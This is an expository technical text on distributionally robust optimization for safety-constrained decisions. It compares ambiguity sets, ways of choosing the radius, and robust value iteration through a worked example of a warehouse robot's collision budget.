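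$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\Big[\max_{z}\ \big\{c(z) - \lambda\, \mathrm{dist}(z, Z^0)\big\}\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find, for each nominal outcome, the destination with the highest cost after transport. The destination need not be in the data, so the set can include unseen outcomes.

We can apply this to the robot by placing "safe" at position 0, "minor contact" at 1 and "severe collision" at 5. Turning a safe outcome into a collision adds 1,000 to the cost over a distance of 5, or 200 per unit. Turning a contact into a collision adds 990 over a distance of 4, or 247.5 per unit, so this second change raises the expected cost more for the same radius. A radius of 0.01 allows 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025 of probability to move from contact to collision. This adds 2.475 to the expected cost, bringing it to 2.975, so the action fails.

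The worst case here is that some contacts become collisions, which could plausibly happen on a slippery floor. Gao and Kleywegt show that for *N* data points, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most *N* + 1 points. Each data point moves as a whole or stays put, except for one that may split in two. In 3,000 episodes with 150 contacts, seven contacts would become collisions, and one more would be split evenly between a contact and a collision.

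If the cost changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity, there is an even simpler bound:

$$\sup_{P:\, W_1(P,P^0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[c(Z)] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P^0}[c(Z)] + L\rho$$

In the example, *L* is 247.5, and the bound is exact at 2.975. It stays exact up to a radius of 0.2, where all the contacts have become collisions. The action would reach its budget at a radius of about 0.0036. If the cost jumps from 0 to 1,000 at the slightest touch and distance is measured on a continuous scale, there is no finite *L*, and the designer has to use the dual formula.

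With this version of the distance, the worst-case expected damage is infinite for any positive radius if damage rises with the square of impact speed and the model sets no upper limit on speed. A tiny amount of probability can move to an enormous speed while staying within the radius, and the expected damage grows without limit as that speed increases. Gao and Kleywegt avoid this by raising the distance to a power *p* that matches the growth of the damage, here *p* = 2. A realistic speed limit would also keep the worst case finite.

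### The distance between outcomes

The positions 0, 1 and 5 were a choice, and another choice can reverse the verdict on the action. With the radius kept at 0.01, the worst-case expected cost varies as follows:

| Positions of safe, contact and collision | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 10.4 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 2.975 |
| 0, 1, 12 | 1.4 |
| 0, 10, 1,000 (same as the costs) | 0.51 |
| Every pair at distance 1 | 10.5 |

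In the last row, the Wasserstein set is the same as the total-variation set. The fourth row shows the tempting mistake of using the costs as positions. This puts a collision very far from everything else, so the most harmful outcome becomes the hardest to reach. The distance should reflect how easily one outcome could turn into another. For the robot, braking trials could show how much extra speed or lost grip would turn a bump into a crash.

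In most robot tasks, the outcomes are states, so the distance must be defined between states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) suggests kinematic distance for a robot arm, path length for navigation, and distance between learned features for high-dimensional observations such as images. It lists a badly specified distance among the choices that can make a method fail. For example, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall may be 20 cm apart in a straight line but 15 m along the corridor. With straight-line distance, the ambiguity set contains models in which the robot passes through the wall, so training guards against something impossible.

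### Comparing the worst-case distributions

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference between divergence and Wasserstein ambiguity sets with greyscale images, each summarized by how many pixels it has at each brightness. The nominal distribution comes from a low-contrast copy of a photograph. The true photograph has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 5.05 from this copy, while a version too dark to show much detail has a divergence of only 2.33. Any Kullback-Leibler ball around the nominal distribution that contains the true image therefore also contains the dark one. In Wasserstein distance, the true image is closer to the copy, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

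An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each brightness, but ignores how alike neighbouring shades are. The same problem can arise when measuring a shift in a robot's movements. If a new floor makes the robot stop exactly 1 cm further along every time, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of stopping positions is 1 cm. But if the old and new positions never coincide, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite.

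In a second comparison, Gao and Kleywegt computed the worst-case demand distribution for a newsvendor who pays one unit for each copy too many or too few. Demand ranged from 0 to 100, and the data came from a binomial or a truncated geometric distribution, with 50 or 500 observations. They chose each radius so that the set would contain the true distribution with probability above 95%. With the Burg entropy set, the worst-case distribution had an isolated spike at the upper limit, which was especially large for the small binomial dataset. The Wasserstein set gave smoother distributions, which in the binomial case had one peak at low demand and one at high demand.

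Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the Wasserstein distributions are more realistic. Their test somewhat favours that result, because demand has an obvious measure of distance and they judge the distributions by how plausible they look. A spike at the worst outcome isn't always a flaw. The robot's safety check, for example, should consider a small probability of a severe collision.

The spike is a bigger problem when nobody knows the worst outcome. Suppose an engineer adds "falls down a staircase" to the list, with a cost of 10,000. The worst case over the total-variation set of radius 0.01 jumps from 10.5 to 100.5, because all the moved probability goes to the new outcome. Over the Wasserstein set, the worst case depends on the position of the fall. If the fall is at position 51, the worst case stays at 2.975, because turning contacts into collisions still adds more cost per unit of distance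 than moving probability to the fall. If the fall is at position 10, the worst case rises to 11.6.

### Sets that use causal structure

A Wasserstein set can still contain unrealistic combinations of variables. Suppose each record in the robot's log has a friction coefficient and a stopping distance, and the distance doubles when friction halves. An ordinary Wasserstein set contains distributions in which the robot needs its low-friction stopping distance on a high-friction floor, because probability can shift along one variable while the other stays fixed.

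Researchers have added restrictions to exclude such cases. *Adapted* optimal transport allows a change at one time step to depend on earlier values but not on later ones. *G-causal* transport also requires changes to follow a causal graph, which records which variables directly affect which others, but it ignores the strength of these effects. A variable with almost no influence in the data could therefore have a strong influence in the worst case.

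Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, go further and keep the equations that link the variables. Each variable *X*ᵢ is a function of its direct causes plus an independent noise term:

$$X_i = f_i(X_{\mathrm{causes}(i)}) + U_i$$

Only the distributions of the noise terms *U*ᵢ may change, and the transport distance is measured between noise values. If friction shifts from 0.6 to 0.3, the equation determines how the stopping distance changes. The resulting set is smaller than the others at the same radius, which should reduce unnecessary caution.

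The exact causal restriction is hard to compute with, so Ehyaei and colleagues also replace it with a penalty. They solve this relaxed problem by combining Sinkhorn's method, a fast iterative algorithm for approximate optimal transport, with a technique for minimizing differences of convex functions. They prove that if the equations are estimated from data, the solution converges to the true one as the amount of data grows.

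The approach assumes that the noise terms are independent, with no hidden common causes, and that the equations stay the same. A deployment may break these assumptions. For example, a worn brake changes the equation for stopping distance, and the set covers this change only to the extent that a shift in the noise can produce the same effect. The designer should therefore fix an equation only if they have good reason to expect it to hold at the customer's site.

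### Matching the set to the harm

If the data contain plenty of examples of the harm that accounts for most of the budget, a Kullback-Leibler set is a reasonable choice, since it is easy to compute and doesn't require a distance between outcomes. The robot's data contain no severe collisions, so its designer needs a set that includes unseen outcomes, or a nominal model with collisions added. A Wasserstein set is the better choice if engineers can defend the distances with measurements. If they can't, a total variation set over all outcomes is easier to justify, although it may rule out many useful actions.

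| Set | What it needs | What it covers | Worst-case cost in the example | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of cost | Reliable moments | Any distribution with those moments | 0.5 | Often a convex program; higher moments are generally NP-hard |
| Kullback-Leibler | Nominal probabilities | New weights on outcomes already seen | 1.32 at radius 0.05 | Search over one variable |
| Likelihood | Nominal probabilities and a full list of outcomes | New weights, plus the costliest unseen outcome | 49.2 at radius 0.05 | Search over two variables |
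| Total variation, all outcomes | Nominal probabilities and a full list of outcomes | Moves to the costliest outcome | 10.5 at radius 0.01 | Sorting outcomes by cost |
| Total variation, seen outcomes only | Nominal probabilities | Moves to the costliest outcome already seen | 0.6 at radius 0.01 | Sorting outcomes by cost |
| Wasserstein | A justified distance between outcomes | Moves to nearby outcomes, seen or unseen | 2.975 at radius 0.01 | Search over one variable, with a maximization for each data point |
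| Structural causal | Causal equations and a distance between noise values | Shifts in causes, with their effects | Needs a causal model | Iterative algorithm for the relaxed version |

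## Choosing the radius

With its outcomes at positions 0, 1 and 5, the robot's example action stays within budget only up to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.0036. The designer therefore needs evidence for choosing a radius of 0.002, which allows the action, over 0.01, which rules it out.

The radius has to allow for sampling error in the observed frequencies, which shrinks as training episodes accumulate, and for deployment shift, which doesn't. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) points out that the usual radius depends on which of these the designer wants to cover. Let *P̂*ₙ be the observed frequencies in *n* episodes, *P*_S the true training distribution and *P*_T the deployment distribution. By the triangle inequality,

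$$W_1(\hat P_n, P_T) \le W_1(\hat P_n, P_S) + W_1(P_S, P_T)$$

If the distance between distributions obeys the triangle inequality, a set centered on the empirical training distribution contains the deployment distribution when its radius is at least the sum of two distances. The first is from the empirical distribution to the true training distribution, and the second is from the true training distribution to the deployment distribution. With more data the first distance goes to zero, and the required radius approaches the size of the shift. The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a designer who uses it can't simply add two radii.

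### Covering sampling error

Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin proved in 2015 how quickly the observed distribution approaches the true one. For an outcome with *d* dimensions (*d* ≠ 2), a distribution without heavy tails and a radius ρ of at most 1,

$$\Pr\big(W_1(\hat P_n, P_S) \ge \rho\big) \le c_1 \exp\!\big(-c_2\, n\, \rho^{\max\{2,d\}}\big)$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that depend on the distribution's tails and on *d*. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability η and solving for the radius gives

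$$\rho_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max\{2,d\}}$$

With this radius, the set contains the true training distribution with probability at least 1 − η. The worst-case cost is then an upper limit on the true expected cost, provided the distribution does not change after training.

The exponent reflects how thinly data fill a large space. If *n* points are scattered through a *d*-dimensional cube, neighbouring points are roughly *n*^(−1/*d*) apart, and probability has to move about that far to get from the true distribution to the data. Without the constants, the radius shrinks as follows:

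| Dimensions | 1,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. The state of a five-joint robot arm has ten dimensions if it includes each joint's angle and speed.

Even in one dimension, the rule can be very cautious. On a line of length 5, the Wasserstein distance is at most 5 times the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For 3,000 episodes, a standard inequality limits that gap to 0.025 with 95% confidence, so the radius is 0.124 and the example action's worst-case expected cost is about 31. Reducing the radius to 0.0036 would take about 3.5 million episodes, yet about 3,330 collision-free episodes were enough to limit the collision probability directly, treating the contact rate as exact. The Wasserstein radius is much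 larger because it allows for every error in the frequencies, including errors in the contact rate, and the worst case then uses the whole radius to make collisions more likely.

A likelihood set uses the data more efficiently here. Kuhn and colleagues describe how likelihood ratios approach a chi-squared distribution as data accumulate, which gives a radius. For three outcomes and 95% confidence, the radius is (log 20)/*n*, or about 0.001 for 3,000 episodes. The worst-case expected cost is then 1.5, the same as in the direct calculation. The approximation is less reliable when an outcome is very rare, so the designer should check it against an exact limit, as the rule of three allows here.

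### Rates that do not depend on dimension

The designer can use a smaller radius by dropping the requirement that the set contain the true distribution. The safety check only requires that the worst-case cost be at least as high as the true cost. Because a fixed policy's expected cost is an average of one number per episode, the error in estimating it from *n* episodes falls as 1/√*n* regardless of dimension.

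Training chooses the policy using the same data, however, so a proof has to cover every policy that training might have selected. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways to do this. Soroosh Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed in 2019 that a radius of order 1/√*n* is enough for structured problems such as linear models. Also in 2019, Jose Blanchet and colleagues required only that the set contain some distribution with the same best decision as the true distribution, and their confidence statements hold in the limit of large samples. In 2023, Rui Gao obtained guarantees for finite samples by limiting how complex the class of losses can be near the best decision.

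A large neural-network policy may not usefully satisfy these conditions. According to Li and colleagues, most of these guarantees also require the radius to shrink to zero as *n* grows, which makes the method a remedy for overfitting. Someone who follows the 1/√*n* rule with three million simulated episodes will have almost no protection against a slippery floor.

### A bound for the deployment environment

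To study a shift that doesn't vanish, Li and colleagues bound the excess loss in deployment, meaning the loss of the trained decision minus the lowest loss that any decision could achieve there. They assume bounded outcomes and losses, and a loss that changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. With high probability,

$$\text{excess loss} \ \le\ L \min_{P \in \mathcal{B}_\rho(P_S)} W_1(P_T, P) \;+\; \Lambda_\rho \;+\; \text{residual}$$

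Here 𝓑_ρ(*P*_S) is the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the training distribution. The first term is *L* times the distance from the ball to the deployment distribution, and it is zero once the ball includes that distribution. The penalty Λ_ρ is the amount by which the loss of the best training decision can rise within the ball:

$$\Lambda_\rho = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{B}_\rho(P_S)} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x_S, Z)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_S}[\ell(x_S, Z)]$$

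where *x*_S is the decision with the lowest expected loss in training. The residual doesn't depend on the radius. It consists of the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the two environments and a statistical error that falls as 1/√*n*.

Earlier bounds for the training environment only got worse as the radius grew, so they gave no reason to choose a positive radius. In the new bound, increasing the radius by one unit reduces the first term by *L* until the ball reaches the deployment distribution, while the penalty grows by at most *L*. The sum is therefore lowest when the radius equals the size of the shift.

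The bound doesn't prove that robust training helps. In an example by Li and colleagues, the penalty grows at the full rate *L*, and the bound is never lower than the one for ordinary training. In the same example, robust and ordinary training give the same decision for any radius below 1. The bound shows a benefit only if the ordinary decision's loss rises more slowly than *L* within the ball.

The first term also shows what happens to a safety certificate when the radius is too small. Suppose the designer uses a radius of 0.004, and the collision probability at the customer's site is 0.002. The site's distribution is then 0.01 from the training frequencies, which puts it 0.006 outside the ball. Expected cost can rise by up to 247.5 per unit of distance, so at the site it could exceed the certified worst case of 1.49 by up to another 1.49, and it is in fact 2.5.

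### Robust satisficing

In robust satisficing, which Daniel Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, the designer chooses an acceptable loss τ instead of a radius. The method then finds the decision whose loss rises most slowly above τ as the distribution moves away from the data:

$$\min_{x,\ k \ge 0}\ k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)] \le \tau + k\, W_1(P, \hat P_n) \ \text{ for every } P$$

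The smallest possible *k* is the fragility. The constraint covers every distribution, however far away, but permits a larger loss at a greater distance.

Suppose the robot could also perform its action slowly. Contacts would happen in 8% of training episodes because people have more time to walk into it, but a severe collision would have a cost of only 300. With cost as the loss, the slow version has an expected cost of 0.8 in training, compared with 0.5 for the fast one. Only the fast version qualifies if the designer sets τ to 0.5. Both qualify if τ is 0.8, and the method picks the slow one because its fragility is 72.5 instead of 246. The slow version's cost stays within the budget of 1.4 up to a distance of 0.6 / 72.5 ≈ 0.0083, more than twice as far as the fast version's. A designer with a hard budget has to set τ below that budget, since the expected cost is only guaranteed to be at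 most τ on the training distribution.

Li and colleagues compared distributionally robust optimization with satisficing when the designer knows something about the shift. If the designer knows its size but not its direction, the radius can be set to that size, and the distance term disappears from the bound for distributionally robust optimization. The bound for satisficing, with a τ derived from the same information, keeps a term equal to *k* times the size of the shift. The penalties of the two methods are about equal, so the comparison favours distributionally robust optimization.

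Satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the size is not. The designer might know that demand will rise, for example, and guess by how much. A ball that reaches the guessed distribution also guards against shifts in every other direction, so its penalty is at least as large as the satisficing penalty. If the guess is also far too small, the deployment distribution is outside the ball and satisficing has the lower bound. This is certain, apart from statistical error, when

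$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}} \le 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

With a fragility of 60% of *L*, the guess would have to be at most 40% of the true distance. If the guess is correct or too large, either method may have the lower bound.

These results compare upper bounds, so a method with the lower bound could still have the higher loss. Li and colleagues therefore ran simulations, including a newsvendor problem with two products where running out of the second was more expensive. When the size of the shift was known and they tested 500 random directions, the robust method generally had lower losses than satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training. When the direction was known, the result depended on whether the methods protected against a shift in that direction. Both methods stocked more of the second product, so if demand rose mainly for the first, large guesses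 of the shift's size made them increasingly worse than ordinary training.

In a stocking problem with ten stores, satisficing cost less than distributionally robust optimization when the guessed radius was much too small. When the guessed radius was too large and initial stock was cheap, the robust method overstocked and did substantially worse than the other two methods. When initial stock was expensive, it could beat satisficing.

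### Measured ranges and past shifts

The best evidence for a radius is usually a measured range for a physical quantity. The designer runs the simulator across the range, computes how far each resulting distribution is from the nominal one, and uses the largest distance as the radius. For the robot, the engineers' limits on wet floors gave a collision probability of 0.0008 with an unchanged contact rate. Moving 0.0008 of probability a distance of 5, from "safe" to "severe collision", gives a radius of 0.004.

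The expected cost in the engineers' scenario is 1.3, but the worst case over the ball is 1.49, which is over budget. The worst case is higher because the ball also contains distributions in which contacts become collisions. If the designer trusts the measured ranges, it is better to use them directly as the ambiguity set. A radius is more useful when the ranges are only examples of what could happen.

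This procedure needs measurements and a simulator that responds correctly to them. It fails if an unmeasured quantity changes, and the range may be based on little data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when to pause and resume a prostate cancer drug. Its tumour model has two parameters, for cell growth and for competition between cells, which are estimated from the blood tests of 32 patients and assumed to be the same across patients. Poor fits for three patients suggest the values may differ between people, so Xie and colleagues let both parameters vary adversarially in training. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as the ordinary one in the fitted model and substantially better when the dynamics shifted.

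When nobody can measure the cause of the shift, the designer can base the radius on how much the distribution changed between earlier sites or periods. If a new site is like a random draw from the same pool as *m* earlier ones, its shift exceeds all of theirs with probability 1/(*m* + 1). With nine earlier sites, a radius equal to the largest past shift is therefore too small 10% of the time. Reducing this to 5% requires nineteen earlier sites.

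Each site also needs enough data. In ten dimensions with 1,000 episodes per site, sampling error alone can put the estimated distance between two identical sites at about 0.5, ignoring constant factors. Rare harms can instead make different sites look alike, since collisions may be absent from every log even where floors differ. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* avoids choosing a radius by building the set from transition models for several regimes, such as periods with different demand. The more the regimes differ, the larger the set. But if every past site had good grip, combining their models won't produce a model of a slippery floor.

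### Held-out environments

Another option is to train a policy at each of several radii and test each policy in environments not used for training. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports such a test for several agents that learn together. Without robust training, the average return was 0.366 in the training environment and 0.037 under a large shift (0.4) in the transitions. Training with a radius of 0.1 raised the return under that shift to 0.214, and a radius of 0.2 raised it to 0.254. Larger radii brought diminishing gains, and every positive radius lowered the return in the training environment to about 0.33–0.35.

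The best training radius doesn't have to equal the size of the shift, since a radius of 0.2 captured much of the benefit against a shift of 0.4. But *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that distributionally robust reinforcement learning had an advantage only when the actual disturbance matched the radius. Designers can't assume a radius that worked on one task will work on another.

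This procedure needs test environments where failures are acceptable, usually simulators or closed test sites. For a safety limit, the designer should choose the smallest radius that keeps the policy within the limit in every held-out environment, rather than the radius with the highest average reward. The procedure fails if the real site is unlike all the test environments. Trying many radii on a few environments also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so a final set of environments that played no part in the choice gives a fairer estimate.

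### How often the certified cost holds

Robust training also produces a certificate, the worst-case expected cost of the chosen decision. A designer who has outcomes from the deployment environment can check how often this certificate holds and adjust the radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) does this after correcting the model at the centre of the set.

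The correction uses outcomes that were not used to fit the model. If 30% of them fall below the model's 10th percentile, the model assigns too little probability to that range. A transport map then moves the model's outcomes to match the observed frequencies and changes the distances between outcomes accordingly. This can reduce the radius a lot. If a model family cannot represent the true distribution, refitting it on more data leaves a fixed error, and any valid ball around the refitted model must have a radius at least as large as that error. With the correction, the valid radius goes to zero as calibration data and simulated scenarios accumulate. The proof covers outcomes that are single numbers within a bounded range.

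In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues chose the radius as follows:

1. For each candidate radius, from smallest to largest, compute the robust decision and its certificate.
2. Divide 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten, and count the batches whose average loss is no higher than the certificate.
3. Choose the smallest radius at which at least 90% of the batches pass. If none qualifies, keep doubling the largest radius until one does.

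For an application to power outages in Indianapolis, they updated the radius every month using the preceding 12 months. The update reacts faster to failures than to successes. If certificates held for only 80% of the cases in that period, the multiplier on the radius rises by 1, and if they all held, it falls by only about 0.11. The method had lower and more stable regret over most of the test period than standard Wasserstein sets around the original or refitted model, including for severe outages. (Regret here is the extra cost compared with knowing each outage's length in advance.)

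As Zhou and colleagues stress, a certificate that holds for average losses doesn't show that the set contains the true distribution. It doesn't even show that the expected cost is below the certificate, which is a serious problem for rare harms. Suppose the robot's true collision probability is 0.001, so its expected cost is 1.5. A batch of ten episodes has an average cost of at most 1.0 if it contains no collisions and at most one contact, which happens 90.5% of the time. A certificate of 1.0 would therefore pass the 90% test even though the action is over budget. Larger batches help only if they are large enough to contain collisions. Another weakness of monthly updating is that the radius grows only after the losses have occurred.

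### Learned radii and separate budgets

A single radius may be too large on calm days and too small on bad ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the radius from current conditions. The training target is a level that forecast errors should exceed only 10% of the time, and further terms account for the size of the radius and the quality of the resulting decisions. In a robot, such a network might predict a larger radius when a sensor detects a wet floor.

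In a test on 20 US stocks, the learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed one, and the annual return was slightly lower (26.3% versus 27.5%). But the forecast error stayed within the learned radius only 76% of the time. Guo attributes this low coverage to training that sacrificed some coverage for performance, and suggests a separate calibration step where strict coverage matters. Without the calibration term in training, the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. A safety application would need the separate step, and the network still couldn't detect a change that doesn't show up in its inputs.

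*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also adjusts the radius, but during language model training. The reward comes from a model of human preferences, whose errors typically grow as the language model moves away from its starting point. The method sets the radius based on this drift, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

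The radius can also differ between parts of the distribution. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) divide the possible outcomes into regions and limit how far probability can move from each one, so the worst case can't concentrate all the movement in one region. If the robot's designer sets a limit of 0.004 for probability leaving "safe" and zero for probability leaving "minor contact", the set still includes the engineers' wet-floor scenario. The worst-case expected cost falls from 1.49 to 1.3, and the action is permitted. These limits are justified only if the braking trials show that a wet floor doesn't turn bumps into severe collisions.

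Papagoudis and Boskos set these budgets by computing how often the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, across a class of distributions the designer chooses. They have no analytical guarantee for finite samples yet, and the budgets are only as reliable as the chosen class. Guo's framework also allows a learned distance that makes movement easier in some directions than others, but the stock experiment used Euclidean distance.

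### Why training data cannot set the radius alone

Every procedure for covering deployment shift relies on some information from outside the training data, even if it is only the designer's choice of test environments. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Tobias Sutter and colleagues that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. To see why, suppose the robot is sold to two customers, one whose site matches the training environment and another whose site has a collision probability of 0.002. The training data are the same for both, so any rule that uses only those data gives both sites the same radius. A radius large enough for the second site rules out an action that may be safe at the first.

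A designer with little information can work backwards from the budget. The example action's limit of 0.0036 corresponds to about one in 55 minor contacts becoming a severe collision. An engineer may be able to judge whether that could happen on the customer's floor, even if they could not suggest a Wasserstein radius. If nobody can, the robot should not use the action there until someone has tested the floor.

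## Computing the worst case over many steps

The robot in the running example takes its risky action once per episode, so its worst case needs only one calculation. Most policies act hundreds of times per episode, and the transition probabilities can be wrong at every step. A designer can't check every combination, since even two candidate models at each of 50 state-action pairs give 2⁵⁰ combined models, or about 10¹⁵. The robust Bellman equation avoids this search by finding the worst case one step at a time.

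### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value of a state under a fixed policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust equation replaces this average with the lowest one the ambiguity set allows:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

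Here 𝒰(*s*, *a*) contains the permitted distributions over next states after action *a* in state *s*.

This gives the worst case because, under any model in the ambiguity set, the policy earns at least each next state's worst-case value from that state onward. Replacing the later rewards with these values cannot raise the total, and neither can picking the worst distribution for the current step. The solution of the equation is therefore never higher than the true worst-case value.

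The minimizing distributions at every state and action together form a single model, and the policy's value under this model equals the solution of the equation. If the model belongs to the ambiguity set, the true worst case can't be higher than the solution either, so the two are equal. Rectangularity guarantees that the model belongs to the set, because it allows any combination of the distributions permitted at each state and action. Without rectangularity, the equation still gives a valid lower limit on the reward, but it may be far too low.

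### Robust value iteration

To find the best policy, let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the worst-case value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. Robust value iteration, as Chi and colleagues present it, computes *Q* as follows:

1. Set *Q*(*s*, *a*) to zero for every state and action.
2. For each state, set *V*(*s*) to the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among the actions.
3. For each state and action, find the lowest average of *V* over the distributions in 𝒰(*s*, *a*).
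4. Set *Q*(*s*, *a*) to *r*(*s*, *a*) plus γ times this lowest average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until *Q* barely changes. The policy then takes the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

Step 3 looks expensive, but the dual problem reduces it to a search over one number. For a total-variation set of radius ρ that includes unseen outcomes, the lowest average is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\big[\min(V(s'), \alpha)\big] - \rho\,(\alpha - V_{\min}) \Big\}$$

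where α lies between the lowest value *V*_min and the highest. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.999 and 0 with probability 0.001, and the radius is 0.01. The best α is 10, and the result is 9.99 − 0.1 = 9.89. Moving 0.01 of probability from the good state to the bad one gives the same answer.

The procedure converges as fast as ordinary value iteration. If two sets of values differ by at most δ in every state, their averages under any distribution differ by at most δ, and so do their lowest averages. Discounting then multiplies this bound by γ in each round. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, about 920 rounds are enough to reduce an error of 100 to 0.01.

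### A machine that can fail at every step

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* at each step. A failure costs 1 and ends the episode. If *C* is the expected discounted cost while the machine is running, then

$$C = p + (1-p)\,\gamma\, C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \frac{p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the expected cost is 0.091. With a total-variation radius of 0.01, the worst case moves 0.01 of probability from "keeps running" to "fails" at every step, which raises the failure probability to 0.011 and the expected cost to 0.527.

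Without discounting, the shift raises the chance of a failure over 100 steps from 9.5% to 67%. The increase is this large because the shift recurs at every step. If it affected only the first step, the discounted cost would be 0.100. A radius that seems small for a single decision can therefore be very large for a sequence. Keeping the worst-case cost at or below 0.1 in this example requires a radius of at most about 0.00011 per step. A designer who estimates a radius from the outcomes of whole episodes shouldn't apply the same number to each transition.

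Value iteration approaches the worst-case cost gradually. If it starts from zero, the estimate is 0.011 after one round, 0.022 after two, 0.463 after 100 and 0.526 after 300. Stopping early would therefore understate the cost, which is dangerous in a safety check. If it starts from the highest possible cost, here 1, the estimates fall toward the worst-case cost instead. After 100 rounds the estimate is 0.584, which overstates the cost and is therefore safe to use.

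### Separate sets for each action or each state

In the most common robust models, the worst case can choose a separate distribution for each state and action. Researchers call such sets (*s*, *a*)-rectangular. An *s*-rectangular set is rectangular only across states, so the distributions for different actions in the same state can share a limit. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets with a limit of the form

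$$\sum_{a} D\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P^0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \kappa$$

Suppose the machine can run in either of two modes, each with a nominal failure probability of 0.001. If each mode has its own radius of 0.01, the worst-case failure probability is 0.011 whichever mode the policy picks. If the modes share a total of 0.01 and the policy always uses one mode, the worst-case probability is still 0.011, because the whole 0.01 can fall on that mode. But if the policy chooses between the modes by a coin flip at each step, the average failure probability is at most 0.006, and the worst-case cost falls from 0.527 to 0.376.

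This benefit exists only if whatever causes the shift cannot react to the coin flip. There is always an optimal deterministic policy with (*s*, *a*)-rectangular sets, but with *s*-rectangular sets, sometimes only randomized policies are optimal. Grand-Clément points out that randomization can be hard to justify to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments.

The shared limit makes step 3 harder because the worst case depends on how often the policy takes each action. Ho and colleagues break the problem into small projections. For each action, they find the smallest departure from the nominal model that lowers the expected value to a given level, then adjust that level until the departures add up to the shared limit. For several common sets, their algorithms are orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary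 value iteration.

### Uncertainty shared between states

Physical causes often link states in ways that rectangular uncertainty sets cannot represent. A warehouse robot may slide down a ramp when friction is low and fail to push a crate aside when friction is high. A rectangular set allows both failures in the same building, even if friction is the same across the whole floor.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability and ends after one step. The outcomes depend on an unknown number *p* between 0 and 1. In the first state, the better action earns 1 − *p* on average. In the second, the policy can take a reward of 0 or a gamble that earns 2*p* − 1 on average. If it gambles half the time, its overall average is

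$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14$$

whatever *p* is. A rectangular set would let *p* be 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The gamble then appears to lose 1 on average, so robust value iteration rejects it, and the guarantee falls from ¼ to 0.

The example also differs from ordinary problems in that no single policy is best from every starting distribution. The best policy never gambles if the episode always starts in the second state, but it gambles half the time if the episode is equally likely to start in either state.

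For uncertainty sets that link states in arbitrary ways, finding the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. The policy has no choices and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting point. The worst case is the model that keeps it away the longest using only the network's links. An extra rule ties the states together by requiring the probabilities of arriving at each point to add up to 1. With *n* points, the expected time to return can't exceed *n* steps, and the worst-case value reaches its lowest possible level, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore also determine whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

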